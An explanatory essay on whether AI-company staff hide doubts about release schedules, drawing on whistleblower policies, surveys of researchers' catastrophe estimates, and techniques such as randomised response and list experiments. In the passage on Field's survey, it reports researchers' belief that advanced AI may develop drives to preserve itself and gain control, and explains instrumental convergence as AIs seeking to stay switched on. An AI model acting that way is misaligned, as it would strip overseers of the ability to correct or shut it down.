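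The catastrophic-risk rule covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a fellow employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover telling a newspaper or other colleagues, though staff would usually find out that others share their doubts by talking to colleagues.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect contractors too and cover reports of risks that are not catastrophic. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it is still pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

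Some companies have also published their own whistleblowing policies. OpenAI first did so in 2024, and its revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and offers ways to report anonymously. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. At that point, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments, according to AIWI. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

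A written policy helps only if staff know about it and trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies. Its campaign page *AI Companies*, which predates Anthropic's policy, reports that many of them did not know of or understand their employer's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would be a trap. In an anonymous survey, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. One former insider said the company automatically told managers when someone took whistleblowing training.

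AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to such a group. The comments show that some insiders expect penalties, but not how common that fear is. There is also a little evidence from behaviour. Among the cases AIWI identified over a recent 12-month period, far more insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists than in their own names.

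Some of this fear may be mistaken. An employee could judge her colleagues' views correctly but overestimate the penalty for speaking up. To correct that belief, a company would have to publish evidence about what happens to people who report concerns. AIWI has asked companies to do this, for example by stating what percentage of those people later left.

### What software engineers felt able to do

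Research on software engineers in general shows in more detail how people weigh these consequences. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people in 2022 about their ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The participants volunteered, so the results do not show how common such concerns are. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time.

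Employers' responses depended a good deal on what the engineer wanted to change. One interviewee found a data error in a simulation of construction cranes, and his colleagues were glad to hear of it because several cranes had recently been in serious accidents. He later worked on software that rounded off house locations and so could wrongly deny people insurance. He proposed flagging borderline cases for further checks. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

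Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself. He saw no point in raising this because it would have meant asking the founders to shut the company down. An engineer at a frontier company who finds a fault that would embarrass everyone on launch day is in the position of the man with the crane, while one who thinks the company should not be racing at all is closer to the man at the payday lender.

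Money affected what people felt able to do. Participants mentioned families to support, medical conditions, and work visas that would require them to leave the country if they lost their job and did not quickly find another. Others found it easier to act because they had savings or, in one case, a late father's life insurance payout. Some feared that former employers would give them bad references.

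Refusing did not always stop the work either. One respondent turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. He felt it might have been more ethical to accept the job and do it badly. His position resembled that of a company that slows down alone and loses the market to its rival. An interviewee who worked on hospital software had more leverage. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update.

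Widder and colleagues argue that engineers mostly lacked the power to resolve their concerns, so helping them spot ethical problems is not enough. This supports the view that penalties and business incentives can prevail over well-founded doubts. But the researchers did not ask participants to estimate how many colleagues shared their doubts, so the study can't rule out that some participants also felt more alone than they were.

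In a larger 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

### How allies change the risk

People who think that doubt is mostly hidden can reasonably reply that fear of penalties depends on how many allies a person expects to have, because a manager can dismiss one engineer far more easily than 40.

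Suppose the manager of the team of 100 will punish two objectors, picked at random, however many there are. Each silent doubter will speak only if her risk of punishment is at most 10 per cent, so she needs at least 20 objectors, including herself. Fifteen people already object. If she joined them alone, her risk would be 2/16, or 12.5 per cent, so she stays quiet. If four others joined at the same time, her risk would fall to 10 per cent, and if all 60 doubters spoke, it would be about 3 per cent.

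Now suppose she believes that she and the 15 objectors are the only doubters. She would sincerely say that she keeps quiet because she fears punishment, but she might speak if she knew that 44 others felt the same way. So when insiders tell AIWI that they fear the consequences of reporting, their answer is compatible with either explanation.

As with the figure on the shared screen, knowing about the other 44 might still not be enough, because she also has to expect at least four of them to speak when she does. The silent doubters would need a way to commit together, such as a joint letter that nobody sees until enough people have signed it.

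The interviews by Widder and colleagues give the reply some support. One participant said that ultimatums work better when management fears losing "a big chunk of employees". Another used the company's staff directory to find people who cared about the same issues, and started reading and discussion groups with them. A third tried to organise a union alone. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers. Support can still come too late for the person who needs it. AIWI recounts how Google's dismissal of a researcher who had studied AI risks led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures and to changes in the company's ethics work.

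Some penalties do not shrink as the number of objectors grows. Under OpenAI's old terms, a departing employee who refused to sign risked losing her equity, and 60 people refusing together would each have run the same risk unless the company gave way. An engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country if she loses her job, however many colleagues lose theirs. If the company is in the first game, its executives might listen to all 60 doubters and still conclude that they cannot slow down alone.

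## The view that researchers really disagree

Both explanations so far assume that most of the team of 100 doubts the release schedule. Suppose instead that only 20 people do, and that 15 of them say so. Then 80 of the 85 people who stay silent have no doubts. Anyone who takes a colleague's silence for agreement will be right 94 per cent of the time, and the team's average guess of 25 doubters is slightly too high.

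On this view, researchers who stay silent usually agree with the work. People who build advanced AI mostly think it is worth building, partly because people who think otherwise never join or have already left. The few who object to a risky development practice lose the argument to colleagues who have thought about it and disagree. Publishing everyone's private views would change little, because staff already know roughly what their colleagues think.

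### Who joins and who leaves

Most of a company's staff can share one view even when the field is evenly split. Suppose 1,000 engineers have the skills a frontier company needs, and half of them think it is right to build advanced AI quickly. The company hires 100 of the 500 supporters but only 25 of the 500 opponents, because most opponents never apply. Supporters then make up 80 per cent of the staff. If five people from each side leave in the first year, that share rises to 83 per cent (95 of 115), even though nobody has hidden their views and the company has punished nobody. A newcomer who knew the field was evenly split and assumed the same of her colleagues would overestimate the opponents' share by about 33 percentage points.

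In a survey from autumn 2019, 31 per cent of AI researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang and colleagues, reports the survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17 per cent of those invited replied. Respondents could say they would resign without having to act on it.

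A few people have left frontier companies over AI risk. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives.

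But worry can also be a reason to stay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the danger. If many people reason as he does, staff at a frontier company could end up more worried than the field at large. The interviews can't show how many do, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and spoke to disproportionately many from safety teams.

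Belief in the power of AI may attract people who are both eager to build it and afraid of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at frontier companies that AI could cause explosive growth by automating its own development. But 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

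Selection also filters people mainly by whether they think advanced AI should be built at all. An engineer who joined because she believes in the project can still think next month's launch is too early, so a company whose staff nearly all support the project may still have many who doubt a particular schedule.

### What worries researchers most

The largest survey of researchers' worries is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL). The team randomly selected 99,516 people who had written AI papers on a popular preprint site and emailed them in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4.3 per cent of the number sent out. Their stated response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the survey. Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations.

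The researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The UCL team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, giving each up to three labels. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, the risk that advanced AI might cause catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction.

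That small figure leaves out people with closely related fears. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together come to 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers carried two of these labels. That is still a small minority, but no other single category is larger.

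O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. Respondents in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if companies attract or keep people comfortable with the technology. But the share who named existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities.

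The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though the UCL team let respondents define it themselves. About half (51 per cent) thought AGI was inevitable. Those who did were more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). This fits the pattern in the interviews, and it means that a researcher who believes the technology will be powerful does not necessarily want to slow down.

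### The chance of catastrophe

Researchers give much more alarming answers when asked for a probability. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024. Earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

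*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that for the latest round AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 people in 2023. Portfolio reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent in December 2024. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent,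 and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The median doesn't show how widely researchers disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more, some as high as 100. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Answers also varied widely in a smaller, more recent questionnaire. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the same danger before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one university put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought it was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

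People who cite the median often drop the second half of the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His institute warns that building superintelligent AI with current methods would end in catastrophe. But a respondent could also have answered 10 per cent by giving all of it to humanity surviving under the permanent control of machines, or by giving 5 per cent to extinction and 5 per cent to machine control.

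A researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is also a poor guide to how fast they want AI to develop. AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who chose a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

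If the team of 100 mirrored this sample, 34 members would want to go slower. If 15 of them spoke up, only 19 of the 85 who did not object would privately want to go slower. This could not be pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, which requires most of the team to privately reject the pace. An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the survey's designers think researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

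The answers also predate the AI incidents and resignations of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll in which nearly 40 per cent of 103 researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In a sample of that size, chance alone could explain the difference from 34 per cent. In the same poll, 48.5 per cent still expected AI to have good effects in the long run, and 29 per cent expected bad ones.

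### How both pictures can be true

The two large surveys reached different people. UCL's sample included social scientists who study AI and researchers who only apply it, while AI Impacts invited only researchers who had published at leading venues. But the same person could easily contribute to both results. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to flood the internet with fake videos. She might well answer the UCL question with "misinformation", particularly if the videos are already appearing, and still count among the 51 per cent in the AI Impacts survey.

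AI Impacts' own results show the same contrast. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

A study led by researchers at MIT put both types of question to a single panel. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts in AI, policy and related fields considered 24 kinds of risk. When they named their top three concerns, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, attracted only 26.8 per cent of them. Yet the panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. (The study set a much lower bar than extinction, since losses of more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe.)

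So people can give a danger a worrying probability and still rank it low among their worries or seldom think about it. Someone who hears only the ranking or only the probability could misjudge a colleague's opinion. For example, an engineer whose teammates talk only about fake videos might wrongly conclude that they dismiss the risk of extinction.

### The dispute over framing and response rates

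Critics have accused AI Impacts of asking questions that lead researchers to give frightening answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarmism. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. They think asking for a probability of extinction reveals very little about the diversity or uncertainty of researchers' opinions, and leaves no room for those who would frame the risks differently.

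AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the finding does not depend on one badly worded question. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and the median was 5 per cent for three of the four precise versions and 10 per cent for the other. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one odd phrase produced the result, but not to the complaint that respondents might never have brought up extinction themselves, because all four versions mention it.

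The complaint about diversity is weaker, because answers that range from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent are diverse, even if headlines report only the median. It is harder to know what each number means, since a researcher who writes "10 per cent" may have a worked-out argument or may just want a number that sounds small but not dismissive.

Wording certainly matters elsewhere in the survey. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this an even chance by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey's designers do not know why the gap is so large. Such different answers to similar questions are a reason to be wary of treating any of the researchers' probabilities as precise.

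Low response rates raise a separate problem, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues took steps to reduce this bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, as they report in the round's main paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This is partly reassuring, but comparing groups can't detect a bias within each group if worried members of every group reply more often than less worried ones.

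In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how large the response bias might plausibly be. In the December 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 34 per cent of those invited, because 68 (34 × 2) is about 51 per cent of 68 + 66. For their true share to be only 10 per cent, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply. Response bias could therefore make a view held by a third of the field look like a majority view, but it would have to be very large to do the same for a rare one.

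Another participant in the discussion suggested raising the response rate by inviting perhaps 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying them much more, say $100 each. The UCL survey would also have benefited, since its response rate was lower than the AI Impacts survey's. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

### Two clusters of opinion

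A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), looked at the beliefs behind these disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded, rating their agreement with nine statements. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers.

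Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. People who think AI is easy to turn off also tend to want AGI sooner.

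Even so, 77 or 78 per cent (Field gives both figures) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These figures total at least 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably think that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously but that some people exaggerate them. A worried engineer who heard such a colleague give only one of these opinions would misjudge the colleague's views.

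Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety rather than disagreement with its premises. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Some people may also have read about safety because they were already worried.

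One part of the study counts against Field's suggestion. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of which warned about dangerous technology, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far, but the result is easier to explain if the two camps have settled views and really disagree.

### Agreeing on tests

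Researchers agree much more about some safety measures than about catastrophe. In 2019, 68 per cent of respondents to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 72 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more or much more safety research. Since only 34 per cent wanted slower development, about half of that 72 per cent must have been content with the current pace or wanted a faster one.

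Agreement was higher still in a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with every statement. About 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and submit it to outside audits. GovAI chose the experts itself, so they do not represent the field, but the result counts against the view that researchers disagree about everything to do with safety.

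People who disagree about catastrophe can still agree on a test, because the test may be worth its cost for ordinary reasons. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of leaking customers' data, which would cost the company $40 million, and a $1 million test would halve that chance. The test would prevent an average of $2 million in losses, so even an engineer who dismisses the risk of extinction should support it.

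Now suppose a six-month pause would cost $100 million and halve both the chance of a leak and the chance of a catastrophe. Two engineers agree to count a catastrophe as a loss of $100 billion. One thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, so he values the pause at about $7 million ($2 million for the leak and $5 million for the catastrophe). The other thinks it is 1 per cent, so she values the pause at $502 million. He will vote against the pause and she will vote for it, even though they vote the same way on the test.

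Real disagreement therefore explains why companies do not pause better than it explains why they skip cheap tests. If nearly everyone at a company thinks a test is worth doing and the company drops it to meet a launch date, competitive pressure or doubts that people keep to themselves are more likely reasons than real disagreement. People who agree in principle may still disagree about details. For example, all 51 of GovAI's experts could favour testing for dangerous capabilities while disagreeing about whether one week is plenty or four are necessary.

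None of these results shows what respondents think their colleagues believe. The 34 per cent who wanted slower development may have thought they were a tenth of the field or most of it. If researchers guessed on average that 10 per cent wanted to slow down, the field would have a prediction gap of −24 points as well as a real disagreement.

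## How anonymous surveys measure private and predicted views

Surveys can get both private and predicted views wrong. An engineer may hide her doubts even in an anonymous survey, and she may misjudge her colleagues' views for reasons unrelated to their silence.

### What an employer can work out

An employer can often identify people in a survey that never asks for names. Suppose a company of 1,000 people asks respondents for their team (20 options), their seniority (four levels) and the quarter in which they joined (12 options). There are 960 possible combinations of answers, about one per employee. If staff were distributed among the combinations at random, about 350 people would have a combination that nobody else shared, and anyone with the staff list could identify them. Dropping the start date leaves 80 combinations with an average of 12 or 13 people in each, although the only senior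 member of a small team could still be identified.

Totals can also reveal individual answers. If a company reports that seven of a team's 12 members think the release schedule is too fast, and elsewhere that seven of the 11 who are not managers think so, anyone who sees both totals can work out the manager's answer. When all six members of a team give the same answer, the total reveals what each of them said.

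To protect respondents, an outside organisation usually runs the survey and keeps individual answers from the employer. It records no names or network addresses, asks for broad ranges instead of exact dates, and reports nothing about groups smaller than, say, ten. It also checks that nobody can work out a small group's answers by subtracting one total from another, and paraphrases written comments because colleagues recognise one another's wording. It should delete the raw answers as soon as it can, because a court might order it to hand over whatever it has kept.

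Staff also have to believe in these protections. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a respondent distorts her answer to a sensitive question only if she has somebody in mind, thinks this person could learn her answer at least approximately, thinks she knows which answer he prefers, and expects bad consequences if she gives a different one. An engineer who imagines her manager reading the results could easily meet all four conditions, even if he couldn't identify her, because he might resent the whole team if most of its members complained. Some insiders told AIWI they suspected that their company's reporting channel was a trap, and they may well think the same of its surveys.

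Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 30 years of indirect ones and found that direct questions usually distorted the results by less than 10 percentage points. The distortion was larger for questions about support for an authoritarian government. According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper, direct questions overstated that support by about 14 points on average across 21 studies. Employees who fear their management may be closer to that case than to the typical one, although a company, unlike an authoritarian government, can't jail people.

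Stronger promises of anonymity do not seem to make survey answers much more honest. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments on ways to encourage honest answers. None of the four that increased anonymity reduced bias. The reviewers note that people answering online may already assume they are anonymous, or may still fear that someone could identify them indirectly.

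Gentler wording reduced the bias in all 18 experiments that tested it, though 12 were from one paper. The question either opens by acknowledging that people differ or offers answers that are easier to admit to. A company might write, "Some people here think we tested the last model for long enough, and others think the launch date cut the tests short." But that sentence also suggests that many colleagues have doubts, so a survey that uses it should ask people to guess their colleagues' views before showing it.

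### Randomised response

Warner proposed in *Randomized Response* (1965) that people would cooperate more if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. To use his method on the release schedule, a researcher gives each engineer a spinner that only the engineer can see. It lands on "I think the schedule is too fast" with probability p, and on "I do not think the schedule is too fast" with probability 1 − p. The engineer says only whether the statement it landed on is true of her.

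If π is the true share of doubters, the share who answer yes is λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). Rearranging this gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If p = 0.7 and 54 per cent of engineers answer yes, the estimate is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.4, or 60 per cent. The researcher gets this estimate without knowing which statement any engineer was answering.

The protection is only partial. If the manager knows that 60 per cent of staff doubt the schedule and sees that one engineer answered yes, he should raise his estimate of the probability that she is a doubter from 60 to 78 per cent (0.42 / 0.54). Whatever he believed beforehand, her answer can change the odds by a factor of at most 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. This kind of limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from what she reports is called differential privacy, and *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised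 Response* (2016) uses it to analyse Warner's design.

Moving p towards one-half protects the respondent better but makes the estimate less precise. With p = 0.7 and 200 respondents, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200) / 0.4, or about 9 points. If all 200 answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be 3.5 points. To match that precision with the spinner, the researcher would need about 1,300 respondents, which may be more people than the company employs.

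The spinner is therefore worth using only if enough people would lie without it. Warner compared the two methods for 1,000 respondents and a true share of 60 per cent, using the average squared error, which includes both bias and random error. With p = 0.7, the direct question was more accurate if 5 per cent of the larger group denied belonging to it, but less accurate if 10 per cent did. The same calculation for 200 respondents gives a break-even point of about 13 per cent.

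Warner assumed that everyone would follow the instructions. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found in nine experiments that people often did not follow them, because they feared that an innocent answer would look like an admission. Some of the estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and a few were negative.

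It is easy to see how this could happen at a company. An engineer who likes the schedule, and whose spinner lands on "I do not think the schedule is too fast", is supposed to answer yes. She may worry that a yes looks like a complaint, and say no. If everyone in her position did this, only 42 per cent would answer yes instead of 54, and the estimate would fall from 60 per cent to 30 even though every doubter had told the truth. If fewer than 30 per cent answered yes, it would be negative. John and colleagues found that a simple change to reduce the fear of misinterpretation made the problem smaller. (Zaal and colleagues describe it as repeating part of the question in the answer labels, so that nobody has to give a bare "yes".)

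Researchers have since invented variants that need no spinner. In the crosswise model, the respondent says only whether her answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one match. The harmless question might be whether her mother was born in the first three months of the year. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested this model and two older variants on 6,505 online workers. They compared what the workers said about cheating in dice games with whether they had cheated. The two older variants did no better than a direct question. The crosswise model produced fewer false denials but more false admissions, so it did no better overall.

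Random answers may explain some false admissions, and *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that the crosswise model is thought to be especially prone to random answering. People who answer at random pull the estimate towards 50 per cent. If the true share is 10 per cent and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 18 per cent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50). A researcher might take this higher estimate as a sign of more honest answers, although it is less accurate.

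The evidence for randomised response is mixed. *Physical and cognitive doping in university students using the unrelated question model* cites an older meta-analysis of 38 validation studies, which concluded that the method was more valid than conventional questioning. In the newer review by Zaal and colleagues, randomised response and related methods reduced bias in 8 of 19 experiments, or 8 of 11 excluding those that John and colleagues had designed to make the method fail. But many of the successes rest on the assumption that a higher admission rate means more honest answers.

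### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question in a count. Suppose a researcher splits 200 engineers at random into two groups of 100. The first group sees four ordinary statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have managed other people", and each engineer reports how many are true without saying which. The second group sees the same four plus "I think the release schedule is too fast". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.6, so about 60 per cent of the second group agree with it.

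*The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) used the method to ask about past thoughts of leaving a partner. The paper traces the method to 1984 and sets out its main assumptions, including that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence does not change how they respond to the other statements. For example, an engineer who has just read a statement about reckless launches may feel petty agreeing that the office is too noisy, which would lower the second group's count.

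The choice of ordinary statements matters. If all five statements are true for an engineer, she can't report her count without admitting that she doubts the schedule. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) warns that a short list makes this more likely, while a long one adds noise and is harder to remember. Zaal and colleagues recommend balancing ordinary statements that most people will agree with and ones that most will reject.

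Even with a good list, a list experiment produces about 14 times as much noise as a direct question, according to an estimate cited by Zaal and colleagues. If that refers to the variance, the standard error with 200 engineers would be about 13 points, so with an estimate of 60 per cent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 85 per cent. *Errata* reports that a direct question has to be off by more than 5.6 points before a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is more accurate, or 3.9 points with 2,000. This threshold shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 200 respondents it would be about 12 points, which is larger than most of the distortions that Blair and colleagues found.

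### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, keeps the question direct and rewards people for honesty, although nobody can check their answers. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each option. Each option then earns an information score:

information score = log (actual frequency / predicted frequency),

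where the predicted frequency is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. (To get the geometric mean of n numbers, multiply them together and take the nth root.) The full scheme also rewards accurate predictions.

An answer gets a positive score when it is more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone on the original team of 100 predicts that 25 per cent will answer "too fast", but 60 per cent do. With natural logarithms, "too fast" scores log (60 / 25) = 0.88 and "not too fast" scores log (40 / 75) = −0.63.

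This scoring rewards honesty because of the false consensus effect. Suppose doubters think 36 per cent of the team share their view, supporters of the schedule think only 11 per cent of the team are doubters, and everyone knows that the two groups guess this way. A doubter then expects 36 per cent to answer "too fast" but most people to have predicted only 11 per cent, so she expects to score about 0.76 for an honest answer and about −0.21 for a dishonest one. A supporter, working from his own estimate of 11 per cent, expects 0.04 for honesty and −0.13 for lying. Each does best by telling the truth, as long as each expects everyone else to do so.

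*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the method needs a large pool of respondents, and that people can sometimes score at least as well by lying together. If every respondent swapped the two answers, the scores would be the same. At a frontier company the incentive might also be too small to matter, since few people would risk their job for a $20 bonus.

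Prelec and two colleagues tried the method on psychologists in a 2012 study. They emailed 5,964 academics at major US universities an anonymous survey asking whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, which ranged from leaving some measurements out of a paper to falsifying data. About 36 per cent responded, though a third of those did not finish. Because the researchers could not pay anonymous people according to their scores, they promised donations to charity. They told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful its members were, as measured by the truth serum, and set no such condition for a control group.

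More people admitted to some of the practices in the truth-serum group than in the control group. In the truth-serum group, 22.5 per cent said they had stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6 per cent in the control group. The share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted was 35 per cent, compared with 27 per cent. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance. The method had little effect on admissions of practices that psychologists found easy to defend, such as leaving out measurements, which about two-thirds of each group admitted. The researchers could not tell whether the incentive had made people more truthful or whether asking them to be truthful was enough.

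They also asked what percentage of psychologists who had used a practice would admit it in a survey, which gives another way to estimate how many had used it. If 45 per cent of an AI company's staff admit to doubting the schedule, and staff think on average that three-quarters of doubters would admit it, the estimate is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 per cent. Its accuracy depends on how well staff guess the share of doubters who would admit it.

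The wording of a question may affect answers as much as incentives do. A later German survey reworded the question about the missing measurements and produced an estimate below 10 per cent, while an Italian replication of the original study found 47.9 per cent. In a smaller survey by Prelec and his colleagues, people admitted to an average of 3.8 out of 25 practices when they had to answer yes or no, but 6 when they could answer "once or twice".

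### Asking people to guess

The answer to a question such as "What percentage of your colleagues think the schedule is too fast?" depends on who counts as a colleague. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 researchers think it is too fast, and so do 90 of its 300 other employees. The figure for the whole company is 37.5 per cent. A researcher who counts only other researchers as colleagues and correctly answers 60 per cent would appear to overestimate by 22.5 percentage points. The problem is bigger in surveys of a whole field, because "the AI community" could mean everyone who publishes papers on AI or the few hundred people a respondent follows online.

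The question should also make clear whether respondents are to predict what colleagues think or what colleagues will report in the survey. Someone who believes that 60 per cent of colleagues have doubts, but that only three-quarters of those will admit it, should answer 60 per cent to the first version and 45 per cent to the second.

People who earn nothing for accuracy may give the first round number that occurs to them, or one that makes a point. An engineer who is angry about the schedule could want management to see how bad things are, and so say that only 5 per cent of her colleagues care about safety. Paying for accurate guesses discourages that kind of protest, but the company then needs a way to reward people without identifying them, such as a donation to charity.

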